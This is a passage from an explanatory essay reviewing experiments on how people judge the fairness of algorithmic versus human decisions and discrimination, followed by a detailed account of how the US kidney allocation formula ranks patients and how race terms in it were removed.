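|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | split | split | split |
| Choice egalitarian | split | split | keep |
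| Meritocratic | split | keep | keep |
| Libertarian | keep | keep | keep |

Participants readily accepted principles they did not share, but they disliked decisions that followed none, such as splitting the tokens someone had earned by effort while letting her keep those she had won by luck. They rated such decisions 1.4 points lower for fairness, whoever had made them. An earlier version of the paper, Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2022), quotes a participant who had gained from such a decision and still did not think it "fair to Player B".

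About 13% of the algorithm's decisions followed no principle, compared with 3% of the humans'. Since people rated such decisions 1.4 points less fair, the extra ten percentage points would lower the algorithm's average fairness rating by about 0.14. People also took off a quarter point because it was an algorithm.

The fault came from how the researchers built the program, which drew separately for luck, talent and effort. Suppose half the people surveyed had wanted to split everything and the other half nothing, each following a clear principle. The program would then have split each kind of token with a probability of one half, making all eight combinations of "split" and "keep" equally likely. Half its decisions would have fitted none of the principles, and only two of the eight combinations match what anybody in the survey wanted. The program was impartial between people, but its results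 were inconsistent, because it decided by chance and could treat two pairs with identical earnings differently.

### Who expects most from an algorithm

People who expect human decision-makers to be biased against them have the most to gain from an impartial one. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) examines women's preference for algorithmic evaluators in three studies with 1,107 participants. Pethig and Kroenung point out that algorithms can reproduce gender bias, but that women often face discrimination from human evaluators too and may turn to an algorithm in the hope of a neutral assessment.

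Experience of discrimination seems to have a similar effect among job applicants. In two experiments, participants had a digital job interview in which either an algorithm or a person made the selection. Overall, using an algorithm made the process seem less fair and the employer less attractive. But applicants who had experienced discrimination tended to view algorithm-based decisions more favourably than other applicants did. This shows only that they objected to the algorithm less, not that they preferred it to a person.

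Bigman and colleagues (2021) studied medical decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, a case closer to the allocation of scarce treatment. Midway through the first wave, the death rate in the United States was 61.6 per 100,000 for Black Americans and 26.2 for white Americans. The researchers examined whether the threat of such inequality makes people more willing to let algorithms decide. Later researchers cite the findings as evidence that members of racial minorities prefer algorithms to human decision-makers because they believe algorithms are fair.

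People who expect to do well with a human judge tend to prefer one. The respected retail managers overwhelmingly chose a human interviewer. In Hamburg, participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely than others to choose the human, perhaps because they hoped a person would appreciate what it had taken to earn the tokens. Those who had only been luckier in the coin toss showed no such preference. An agency that replaces its officials' discretion with an algorithm should probably expect the loudest objections from applicants whom the officials used to favour, though these applicants may not mention favour when they object.

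### A good result makes a fair procedure

Recent work on allocation by AI suggests that how people judge a procedure depends heavily on whether it gives them what they want. For *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with 929 German participants, close to representative of the country in age, gender and education. An AI system appeared to allocate four things among them and 40 other people: tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Each participant entered some preferences, waited for the supposed others to finish, and then learned whether they had received the option they wanted. There were no other people and no AI, and the researchers assigned the results at random.

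The researchers also varied what participants learned about the system. Some got no explanation, some read a short summary of the factors it had considered, and others got a technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences.

Getting the preferred option had by far the strongest effect. It raised ratings of both the outcome's fairness and the procedure's fairness, although the procedure was the same for winners and losers. The amount of explanation had no overall effect on either rating. Esch and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. A value above 1 favours the effect and a value below 1 counts against it. For the procedure's fairness, the Bayes factor was about 10¹⁵³ for getting the preferred option and practically zero for the amount of explanation.

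This is a reason to doubt that publishing a formula will lead the public to judge it on its merits. Applicants may approve of a biased rule if they get the kindergarten place, or condemn a good one if they are turned down. But everyone in the experiment was dealing with an AI, so it cannot show whether people would judge a human official with less self-interest. The explanations described how the system worked in general, and none revealed a rule that favoured one group over another. People might pay more attention to an explanation that gave them something to object to.

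### What the lack of a motive rules out

People are right that a program has no motives of its own. If they fear that the person deciding will favour friends or dislike foreigners, it is reasonable to hand the decision to a fixed rule.

People who believe that an algorithm applies its rules to everyone alike are wrong to conclude that its unequal results cannot be biased. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply to a company whose program never reads their sex. The program selects for interview everyone who has worked without a break for the past ten years. Fifteen of the men (30%) and five of the women (10%) qualify, because more of the women have taken time off to care for children.

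The program has applied the same rule to every applicant, as Bonezzi and Ostinelli's participants would expect. The rule is impartial only if the job really requires ten unbroken years. If it doesn't, the company is putting applicants who took a break, most of them women, at a disadvantage that the purpose of hiring doesn't justify.

The experiments mostly did not draw participants' attention to this problem. In the university scenario, the program admitted "the best students" based on their academic qualifications, but participants were not told who had decided what made a student best, or how. The researchers note that they did not study attitudes towards the people who calibrate an AI, and suggest that trust in its impartiality may be inseparable from trust in those people.

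People respond to the content of a rule when studies do draw attention to it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that people disagree about whether "affirmative" algorithms, which deliberately favour disadvantaged groups, are fair, with views differing by politics and race. An affirmative algorithm has no more motives than any other, so the disagreement must be about the values its designers chose.

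People also pay attention to what information an algorithm uses. Chugunova and Luhan report that in a hiring experiment by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, participants of all kinds liked an algorithm better once it no longer used gender. Wanting this is sensible, but removing gender may achieve less than people expect. The program that invited three times as many men as women had never used gender.

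## How people react when an algorithm discriminates

Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people are slower to suspect an algorithm of bias because they believe algorithms are impartial. In the largest set of experiments on how people react when they know an algorithm has discriminated, participants were less outraged than when a person had done the same thing, apparently because they saw less prejudice behind it.

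### The same ratings from a person and a program

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) recruited more than 3,900 people for the eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. Most of the studies concerned AeonTech, an invented software company that received many applications from women but hired almost none of them. The cause was the first stage of hiring, in which applications were rated from one to five stars and women were systematically rated lower. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had assigned the ratings, and others read that a self-learning algorithm had.

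In the first study, 240 people rated either the specialist or the algorithm on scales from 0 to 100. They rated the algorithm as less prejudiced (54, against 72 for the specialist) and more objective (51 against 25). They also thought it had discriminated less (80 against 89), although both had treated women in exactly the same way.

In the second study, 804 people also rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discrimination. Outrage averaged 61 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the specialist did (d = 0.42). Perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole difference, so at the same level of perceived prejudice, people were about equally outraged at the algorithm and the specialist. This does not prove that perceived prejudice caused the outrage, since people who are already angry may be quicker to see prejudice.

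The difference in outrage was not statistically significant among the first 240 participants, and the researchers then recruited more, which raises the risk of a false positive. But they found the effect in five further experiments, which covered race and age as well as gender. The best estimate of its size is probably the one from the largest of these, with 1,503 people who roughly represented the British population, where the effect was smallest (d = 0.26).

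Technology workers might be expected to excuse algorithms less because they understand them, but in one survey they were less outraged when a program discriminated than when a person did. Workers at five Norwegian companies imagined that their own company had put either a program called Compnet or a Mr Davie in charge of hiring programmers, and that Compnet or Mr Davie had penalised every CV containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". (The example came from a tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped.) Among the 155 workers whose answers were analysed, outrage was high in both cases, at 6.16 for the program and 6.60 for Mr Davie on a seven-point scale (d = 0.34).

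The difference was larger among workers who said they knew more about AI, and absent among those who said they knew little. Perhaps people who know how such systems learn see bias as a flaw in the data rather than a sign of ill will, but the study did not test this. Workers were about as likely to want an apology or an internal audit when the program had discriminated as when Mr Davie had.

### What the company gains

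The evidence is mixed on whether an organisation can escape blame by automating its decisions. In another of the studies, 482 people rated their outrage at AeonTech itself before and after learning about the discrimination. Before, they were more outraged if it used an algorithm (24 against 11), because many disliked a program screening applicants. Afterwards, the averages were 65 and 60, a difference that was not statistically significant. Outrage rose less for the company with the algorithm, but it had started higher, so the company ended up no better off.

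When people compared two companies side by side, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly for discriminating (54 versus 60). They also gave that company less credit for hiring unusually many women (42 versus 51).

The difference was larger for legal liability. In one study, 240 men read that the rejected women had sued AeonTech for intentional discrimination under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act. The men's average support for holding the company liable was 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the women and 67 when the specialist had (d = 0.61). This difference is not unreasonable, because the claim requires proof of intent and a biased program is weak evidence of what its owners intended. But US law also recognises claims of disparate impact, where a rule affects a protected group unequally, whether or not anyone intended it. The study did not measure support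 for such claims, and someone who looks only for a motive may not realise that they exist.

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a RAND survey experiment on decisions about employment and unemployment, found no such leniency. American participants were slightly more willing to take legal action over a problematic decision when an algorithm had made it. They also thought algorithms were less fair, more error-prone and less transparent than humans, but not consistently more or less biased. These results may be compatible with Bigman's, because people can sue over a mistake without thinking that anyone was prejudiced.

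### Whose motive people look for

If people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates because they see no prejudice behind it, evidence of prejudice should restore their outrage. Bigman and colleagues tested this with 964 people, who read a version of the Compnet story set at Amazon. Some were told who had made the program. In one version, it was a company founded and run by men that was known as a hostile workplace for women, paid them less than men, and had 95% male programmers. In another, it was a company founded and run by women that was known for treating women well, and employed and paid both sexes equally.

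| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Compnet, with sexist makers | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Compnet, with makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Compnet, with egalitarian makers | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When the program's makers were described as sexist, it caused as much outrage as Mr Davie did. When they were described as egalitarian, it caused less outrage than when participants knew nothing about them. Yet Compnet penalised the same CVs in every version. The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have let their opinion of the company affect how they judged everything connected with it.

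The results suggest that people react to a designer's motives when they know about them, and otherwise tend to overlook that the designer may have had motives at all. Few real applicants know who designed the algorithm that ranks them, so they are like the participants who learned nothing about the designers.

Even when people know the makers' reputation, it is a poor guide to whether a rule is impartial. The public would probably be more forgiving if a well-meaning team had written the earlier rule about ten unbroken years of work, but the women it excluded would be no better off.

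Seeing more prejudice in an algorithm does not always make people angrier at what it did. In another study, 801 participants read about a discriminatory algorithm described either as a calculating tool or as "just like a human being", with tastes of its own. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues plausibly suggest that people are also more inclined to trust and forgive a humanlike machine, which cancelled out the effect of the extra prejudice.

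### Conflicting results

In four studies by Surdel and colleagues, including Bigman, people thought an algorithm more sexist than a human who had done the same thing. This finding is harder to explain. The earlier explanation, that people were unsure whether the results were biased, cannot account for the conflict with the Bigman studies, because the scenarios in both sets stated outright that the algorithm had treated women worse. Both sets found that perceived motives affect how people react, but they disagree about whether an algorithm's motives or a human's seem worse. The answer may depend on details of the scenario that nobody has yet identified.

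Some evidence also suggests little difference. An article in City Journal describes experiments that compared reactions to humans and machines in many scenarios. It reports that people mostly judged the two "quite similarly" when they were biased in decisions such as hiring and school admissions.

A more recent study supports the idea that people take discrimination by AI less seriously than discrimination by humans. In *When AI is sexist* (Akay, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States each read an invented news report about AI systems discriminating against women, human experts or officials doing so, or an unrelated topic. People who read about AI recognised the discrimination about as readily as those who read about humans. But they rated it as less of a threat to women, by about one point out of seven in Türkiye (4.52 against 5.56) and by less in the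 United States.

This did not make them less willing to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. That is only mildly reassuring, because the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between AI and humans. Even reading about human discrimination did not make people more willing to act than reading the unrelated story did.

### People in the group that loses out

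Bigman and colleagues mostly studied people whom the discrimination did not affect. In their large British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm rather than a person discriminated against women. The difference among women was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, studied only members of groups that algorithms had discriminated against. They argue that such people react more negatively when an algorithm seems to put people into social groups and rely on stereotypes, as humans do. In one experiment, 191 women read about a recruitment algorithm biased either against women or in their favour. Those who read about bias against women thought worse of the company, partly because they were more inclined to believe that the algorithm relied on ideas such as "women are emotional".

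Three more experiments varied the explanation for the bias. One was unrepresentative training data, meaning the algorithm learned from examples that did not reflect the people it would be used on. Another was a proxy, a characteristic that stands in for a protected one, as a postcode can for race. The third was a statistical rule based on historical facts about a group, such as that women take more leave to care for relatives. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more favourable to the organisation.

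| Algorithm biased against participants' group | Participants | Explanation | Rating with explanation | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for doctors entering a hospital | 366 African Americans | Unrepresentative data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| Car insurance pricing | 380 African Americans | Proxy | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| Online course offers at a university | 422 women | Statistical rule | 4.66 | 4.11 |

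People thought worse of the organisation when its algorithm discriminated because of unrepresentative data or proxies, but better of it when the algorithm applied a statistical rule. Participants seem to have seen the rule as objective because it had a factual basis. This leniency is hard to justify, since a rule that marks down every woman because women take more leave on average penalises each of them for other women's behaviour.

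Members of the affected group did not always object, even without such an explanation. African Americans who learned only that the hospital's system had failed Black doctors were about as willing to recommend the hospital as those who learned that it had favoured Black doctors. They were, however, far less forgiving of the insurer.

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also analysed 2,244 complaints mentioning algorithms, software, computers or automation that older Americans had sent to a US financial regulator. Complaints with words suggesting discrimination were more negative in tone and more likely to contain words associated with stereotypes of old age. This is weak evidence, because they counted any word containing "fair" as suggesting discrimination, which would include the name of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and treated a mention of a grandchild as a sign of stereotyping.

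None of these experiments included a human decision-maker, so they show what makes reactions to a biased algorithm harsher or milder, but not whether a biased person would have provoked a stronger reaction. Still, they fit the finding about Compnet's makers, since in both cases people were harsher when something about the program reminded them of human prejudice.

### Explaining where the bias came from

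If people excuse algorithms because they see no prejudice in them, explaining that an algorithm can learn prejudice from past human decisions might help. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 716 Americans. All read about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. About half first read an account of past and present racial discrimination in American hiring. Separately, some learned that the algorithm had been trained on past human decisions, and others learned both this and that it would repeat any bias in those decisions.

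On average, participants thought the algorithm was unfair, whatever they had read. Explaining how it learned made more of them believe that algorithms perpetuate past biases, but barely changed their ratings of fairness or trust. The account of past injustice had no overall effect either, because it shifted the ratings of white participants and all other participants in opposite directions. On a scale from −3 to 3, white participants' average rating of the outcome's fairness fell from −1.32 to −1.59, while the other participants' average rose from −1.56 to −1.17.

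Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people of human bias may make an algorithm look more objective by comparison. The University of Exeter study had a similar result when participants were asked about human recruiters first. But only 127 of the 344 participants in the second group identified as Black, so most did not belong to the group the algorithm had marked down.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* reports two experiments by the same researchers, with 1,193 Americans in total. Participants read about an algorithm that advised companies on whom to interview or courts on whom to release on bail. Depending on the version, the algorithm treated all groups alike, favoured historically privileged groups or favoured historically marginalised ones. A fourth version gave no information about how it treated groups.

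People of all political leanings and races approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated this about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it about as badly as favouring the privileged. For bail, the main division was between white participants, who disliked it, and others, who did not. The researchers trace part of the disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised.

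Participants who learned nothing about how the algorithm treated groups thought it was less fair than did those who read that it treated everyone equally. So people do not fully assume that an algorithm treats everyone equally, even if they expect more equal treatment from algorithms than from humans.

### When an algorithm gets the benefit of the doubt

People seem most willing to excuse a biased algorithm when they know nothing about its makers, or when its rule appears to rest on facts about a group. They are much less willing when they learn that its makers were sexist, when it seems to rely on stereotypes, or when someone tells them plainly that it favours the privileged. These reactions depend heavily on signs of prejudice. Such signs help people detect ill will, but they can be absent when a rule gives some people less weight for reasons that its purpose does not justify.

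Most of this evidence concerns hiring, and we can only infer that it applies to organs, school places or homes. Many people already dislike algorithms in hiring, so they may trust a school lottery more, or a formula that allocates kidneys less. If the pattern does carry over, the public would quickly condemn an official who entered false data to help a friend, but would be slower to object to an eligibility rule that excluded far more people if a committee had adopted it years earlier and nobody could point to a bad motive.

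## The formula that ranks kidney patients in the United States

For decades, a multiplier in a laboratory formula delayed when many Black Americans began to build up waiting time for a kidney. This delay did not require ill will from the doctors who used the formula, and the computer program that ranked patients did not use their race. The ranking rules are public, including their coefficients, so it is possible to trace how that multiplier and several other value choices affected who was offered a kidney.

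### How a match run is built

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which a federal agency oversees, writes the national rules for sharing out organs from people who have died. When a kidney becomes available, a computer produces a match run, the ranked list of compatible patients for that one organ, and the organisation that recovered the kidney offers it down the list. Under the rules that OPTN (2024) brought into force on 31 October 2024, there are four steps:

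1. The computer removes patients whose blood type does not fit the donor's, or whose antibodies would attack the donor's tissue.
2. It assigns the kidney to one of four quality bands, using a donor score called the KDPI. The bands run from 0 to 20% (the best kidneys), 21 to 34%, 35 to 85%, and 86 to 100%.
3. It sorts the patients into classes, using a different table for each band. Everyone in a higher class comes before everyone in a lower one.
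4. It ranks the patients within each class by points.

Even the first step includes a value choice. A kidney from a type O donor could go to patients of any blood type, but the rules normally reserve it for type O patients. If the rules required only compatibility, type O patients would compete with everyone else for the only kidneys they can accept.

The formula sorts patients into 43 classes for the best kidneys. Patients whose antibodies rule out almost every donor come first, wherever they live. Three groups listed within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital come next: people who have donated an organ, people who joined the list as children, and people who are running out of ways to be connected to a dialysis machine. Most adults are in class 28 or 39 if they are listed within that distance, and in one of the last few classes if they are not.

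The main sources of points are these:

| Reason | Points |
|---|---|
| Each year of waiting time | 1 |
| Antibodies against 50–59% of donors | 0.48 |
| Antibodies against 98% of donors | 24.40 |
| Antibodies against 100% of donors | 202.10 |
| Having donated an organ | 4 |
| Being 10 or younger, for a kidney in the best two bands | 1 |
| Partial or full match on one kind of tissue marker (HLA-DR) | 1 or 2 |
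| Being listed close to the donor's hospital | up to 2 |

A year of waiting is worth one point, so the points in the table can also be read as years of waiting. Having antibodies against 98% of donors is worth the same as 24 years on the list. The number is so large because such a patient can accept only about two donors in a hundred and might otherwise never be at the top of the list when one of them appears. For kidneys in the worst band, only waiting time and distance earn points.

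Children benefit more from the classes than from the points, but only for kidneys in the best two bands. Anyone who registered before turning 18 keeps the higher class in adulthood. Their waiting time also starts on the day they register, however well their kidneys still work. Someone who registers a week after turning 18 has to meet a medical threshold first. There are good reasons to favour children, since kidney failure can stunt their growth, but no medical fact makes the 18th birthday the right cutoff.

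The computer sorts patients into classes before it compares their points, and the points for distance show why that order matters. Inside the circle, they fall steadily from 2 at the donor's hospital to 0 at 250 miles. Just outside it, they jump to 4, then fall to 0 at 2,500 miles. A patient listed 240 miles away therefore gets 0.08 points, while one listed 260 miles away gets 3.98. In an earlier briefing, OPTN described the circle as a "hard boundary" that these points cannot lift anyone across. A critic who read only the points table would misjudge which patient is ahead.

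Some kidneys never reach patients who need only a kidney. If the donor also gives a heart, lung, liver or pancreas, the rules require the organisation to offer the kidney first to certain patients who need both organs.

### Scoring the donor and the patient

The KDPI, or Kidney Donor Profile Index, estimates how likely a donor's kidney is to fail compared with those of other recent donors. It has eight inputs: the donor's age, height, weight, history of high blood pressure, history of diabetes, level of creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood), whether the donor died of a stroke, and whether the heart had stopped before doctors declared death. The computer adds a weighted term for each, converts the sum to a relative risk, and calculates the percentage of recent donors whose risk was as low or lower. Diabetes, for example, adds 0.2577 to the sum, which multiplies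 the estimated risk by e^0.2577, or about 1.29.

The patient's score is the EPTS, for Estimated Post-Transplant Survival. It is the percentage of adults on the waiting list who could expect to live longer after a transplant, so here too a low figure is good. It has four inputs: age, years on dialysis, diabetes, and any earlier organ transplant. For someone over 25 who is on dialysis and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, the formula reduces to:

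raw EPTS = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

An earlier transplant adds 0.398 to a patient's raw score. Diabetes adds 1.262 and reduces the effect of the other terms. OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table* (2025) converts the raw score into a percentage, and patients with a raw score of about 1.52 or lower are in the best 20%.

EPTS affects the ranking mainly for kidneys in the best band, where patients with the best 20% of scores go into a higher class. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) calls this longevity matching. A kidney that could last decades is partly wasted on someone who will die much sooner, and a young patient whose kidney wears out returns to the list for another.

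Suppose two patients are listed at the same hospital, 100 miles from the donor's. Both have the donor's blood type, no troublesome antibodies and no matching tissue markers, and neither has diabetes or an earlier transplant. Patient E is 60 and has been on dialysis for six years. Patient F is 40 and has been on dialysis for two years.

| | Patient E | Patient F |
|---|---|---|
| Raw EPTS | 2.26 | 1.05 |
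| EPTS | 53% | 11% |
| Points for waiting and distance | 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 | 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 |
| Class for a kidney with a KDPI of 50% | 28 | 28 |
| Class for a kidney with a KDPI of 15% | 39 | 28 |

For the average kidney, E and F are in the same class and E is ahead on points. But F is in a higher class for the excellent kidney, so she ranks ahead of E no matter how many more years he has waited.

Waiting can even count against a patient. F earns a point for every year on dialysis, but each year also makes her older and raises her EPTS. If the cut-off stays where it is, she will drop out of the best 20% in a little over four years. If she had diabetes, her EPTS would already be 37%, and she would rank behind E for a kidney in the best band. Under the 2025 table, nobody aged 58 or over can be in the best 20%, however fit they are.

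The score is only moderately accurate. Given two recipients, it picks the one who will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OPTN's kidney committee asked for only four inputs to keep the score simple and transparent, and the guide estimates that using every available factor would raise the figure to just 72%. But even a small loss of accuracy can matter to particular groups. *The Simplified EPTS Score* reports that when more risk factors were added, about 2,000 patients dropped out of the best 20% and a similar number entered it. Women, Asian patients and people with polycystic kidney disease were among those more likely to be in the top group under the fuller score, so the simpler formula probably keeps some of them out.

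OPTN defends the score by saying that it only divides patients into two broad groups and does not rank individuals. The score is better at telling a very healthy patient from a very sick one than at separating two similar ones. But any cut-off falls between similar patients, and someone at 21% is in a lower class for the best kidneys than someone at 20%. If a hospital has not verified all four inputs, the computer classes the patient as outside the best 20%.

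### Years to live against years already waited

Patient E's claim is based on how long he has been on dialysis, and Patient F's on how many years she could gain from a good kidney. Ranking them requires a value judgment, as in the earlier example of three patients and one kidney.

OPTN's kidney committee worked on this problem for about ten years. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) is the main history of that work. An early proposal would have relied heavily on "life years from transplant", the difference between how long a patient could expect to live with a new kidney and without one. It appealed because the same number of kidneys would produce more years of life. But older people generally have fewer years to gain, and critics objected strongly that the proposal would push them down the list because of their age.

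A 60-year-old patient can reasonably say that the rest of his life matters as much to him as a 30-year-old's does to her, and that he has already waited longer. Supporters of the score could reasonably answer that it did not penalise age itself, and that the younger patient has lived fewer years and stands to lose more.

In 2011 the committee suggested giving the best 20% of kidneys to the patients expected to live longest, and most of the others to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials warned that matching people by age might break the law against age discrimination, and the committee dropped that part. In 2012 OPTN published a proposal meant to increase survival after transplants and to help patients at a biological disadvantage, such as those with many antibodies or blood type B. The new system took effect in December 2014.

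The allocation policy divides up the kidneys rather than setting a general exchange rate between a year of life and a year of waiting. For the best fifth of kidneys, expected survival has priority over waiting time. For the rest, waiting time matters most among ordinary adults. This is a reasonable compromise between two legitimate purposes, but survival data cannot show that the share should be a fifth rather than a tenth or a half. The compromise also keeps age in the formula but limits how many kidneys it affects. EPTS estimates how long a patient will live after a transplant, not how much longer than on dialysis, so it gives no extra priority to patients who would soon die without a kidney.

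Under another change made in 2014, waiting time counts from the start of regular dialysis, even if the patient joins the list years later. Patient D in the earlier example, whose clinic never referred him, would still be missing from the list. But if another clinic eventually added him, he would get credit for all his years on dialysis.

### A threshold of 20 and a multiplier of 1.16

An adult can also start earning waiting time before dialysis, once she is registered and her kidneys filter no more than 20 millilitres of blood a minute. Doctors usually estimate this rate from the creatinine in a blood sample. The older equations also included the patient's race, which raised the estimate for a Black patient by about 16 to 18%, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*.

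Two registered women of the same age with identical blood tests might both have an estimate of 18 before any adjustment for race. If one is white, she is below 20 and her waiting time starts. If the other is Black, her estimate becomes 18 × 1.16 = 20.9, so her waiting time doesn't start until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.2. If that figure falls by two units a year, the drop from 20 to 17.2 takes about 1.4 years, and she loses 1.4 points. Her waiting time would start with dialysis at the latest, but she would not get back the time she had lost. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, describes the same disadvantage for Black patients who joined the list before they needed dialysis.

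The match run applied the threshold of 20 to everybody in the same way. The unequal treatment was in the data it received.

The multiplier came from studies in the 1990s that found higher creatinine levels in Black participants, which the researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. HCPLive calls this a misconception and a stereotype. Even if the average difference were real and correctly explained, the equation made the same adjustment for every Black patient, whether muscular or frail. It gave some patients lower priority because of a generalisation about other people, which the purpose of the waiting list does not justify.

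OPTN banned the use of race in these estimates on 27 July 2022. This protected new patients but did not restore the waiting time others had already lost. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023) reports that OPTN's board voted unanimously to restore that time, effective 5 January 2023. (UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, has long run the system under contract.) Hospitals had to identify the Black patients on their lists, recalculate those patients' old results without race, and apply for an earlier starting date where the new figures supported one. The remedy deliberately considers race, but only to give patients the waiting time they would have had if the threshold had been applied without the multiplier.

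From January 2023 to June 2025, more than 21,000 patients received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates of a March 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes the study as a quasi-experiment covering 181,314 transplant candidates. The researchers linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients.

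Other patients do not seem to have lost much. HCPLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for the comparison group of other patients. A kidney that goes to one person can't go to another, so other patients must have lost some transplants unless the supply grew, but the loss was spread over many people and may have been too small to detect.

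The increase among Black patients has since levelled off. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the policy made up for a historical wrong, but that getting onto the list remains the challenge. Restored waiting time doesn't help patients whom no hospital has listed. Hospitals have also applied the correction unevenly, according to Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works.

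### The donor's race

The donor score also included race until 31 October 2024, as a term in the published allocation formula itself. *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (Booker, 2025) explains that a donor being Black could raise the KDPI by up to 20 percentage points, and so could a hepatitis C infection. Either factor made a kidney look worse on paper, which could put it in a band with different priorities and made surgeons more likely to turn it down.

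The formula was based on transplants from 1995 to 2005, when hepatitis C in a donor was a good reason for caution. New drugs have since made results from infected donors about as good as those from others. Race was a poor substitute for whatever genetic differences might affect how long a kidney lasts. OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee sponsored a new version of the formula that uses neither race nor hepatitis C status.

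In the first six months, the median KDPI of Black donors fell from 69% to 58%, while that of white donors rose from 57% to 64%. White donors' median estimated risk barely changed, so their kidneys had not become worse. Their KDPI rose because it compares donors with one another, and when some donors' scores fall, others' rise. Booker also ran both formulas on the same donors and found that the new one put about a third of Black donors in a better band than the old one did.

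The one-year results are harder to interpret. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the year before the change with the year after. Black donors' share of the best band rose from 6.9% to 16.9%, and their share of the worst band fell from 22.9% to 12.4%. The table shows the percentage of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted.

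| KDPI band | Black donors, before | Black donors, after | Other donors, before | Other donors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| 21–34% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| 35–85% | 78.9% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| 86–100% | 37.0% | 34.4% | 27.4% | 33.3% |
| All kidneys | 66.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 72.1% |

The share of Black donors' kidneys that surgeons used fell in every band but rose overall, because many of these kidneys moved into better bands, where surgeons use nearly all kidneys. The overall gap in use between kidneys from Black donors and those from other donors shrank from 3.2 percentage points to 0.6.

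He and his colleagues suspect that transplant centres may still be judging these kidneys by old habits. Part of the fall within bands was to be expected. Under the old formula, a Black donor needed better results on the other factors to land in the same band as a white donor, so surgeons were right to use those kidneys more often. Removing the penalty ended that advantage, and the rate of use should have fallen to about the level of other donors' kidneys. In three of the four bands it fell below that level, most clearly in the widest band, where surgeons used 72.6% of kidneys from Black donors and 76.6% of the rest. That is consistent with lingering prejudice against these kidneys, but the widest band covers organs of very different quality, and a comparison by band cannot rule out other differences between the donors.

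The new formula may not explain all of the overall improvement either. Use of other donors' kidneys also rose, and the government changed other transplant rules during the same period. The formula stopped penalising kidneys from donors with hepatitis C, but surgeons can still decline them, and Booker found that the share that went unused rose slightly in the first six months, from 28.5% to 31.0%.

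### Who sets the weights

OPTN has long planned to replace the classes with a single composite score, in which each factor contributes a share of the points and no boundary is absolute. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (Temple, 2024) describes how the kidney committee tried to set the weights. The committee settled on ten factors, including waiting time, antibodies, whether the patient is a child, distance, and matching EPTS to KDPI. In 2021 it asked patients, professionals and the public which of these mattered most. Researchers at MIT then searched for weights that would meet the committee's goals, and another group simulated the results.

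The simulations could predict the effects of each set of weights, but the committee still had to choose one. When childhood carried 15% of the points, for example, kidneys for children travelled a median of about 500 nautical miles. The MIT team found that cutting the weight to about 12% would reduce the distance to around 300 miles and still give children roughly the same access as under existing policy, or better. The committee feared that fewer children would get transplants, so it kept the higher weight and asked the public for its opinion.

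The committee faced a similar choice about antibodies. In the first simulations, access fell for the patients who are hardest to match. The MIT team designed a new scale that improved their access but reduced it for patients whose antibodies rule out 80 to 99% of donors. The committee considered that loss "tolerable" because transplant rates would become more equal across the groups. This was a judgement about which patients' chances could be reduced to help others.

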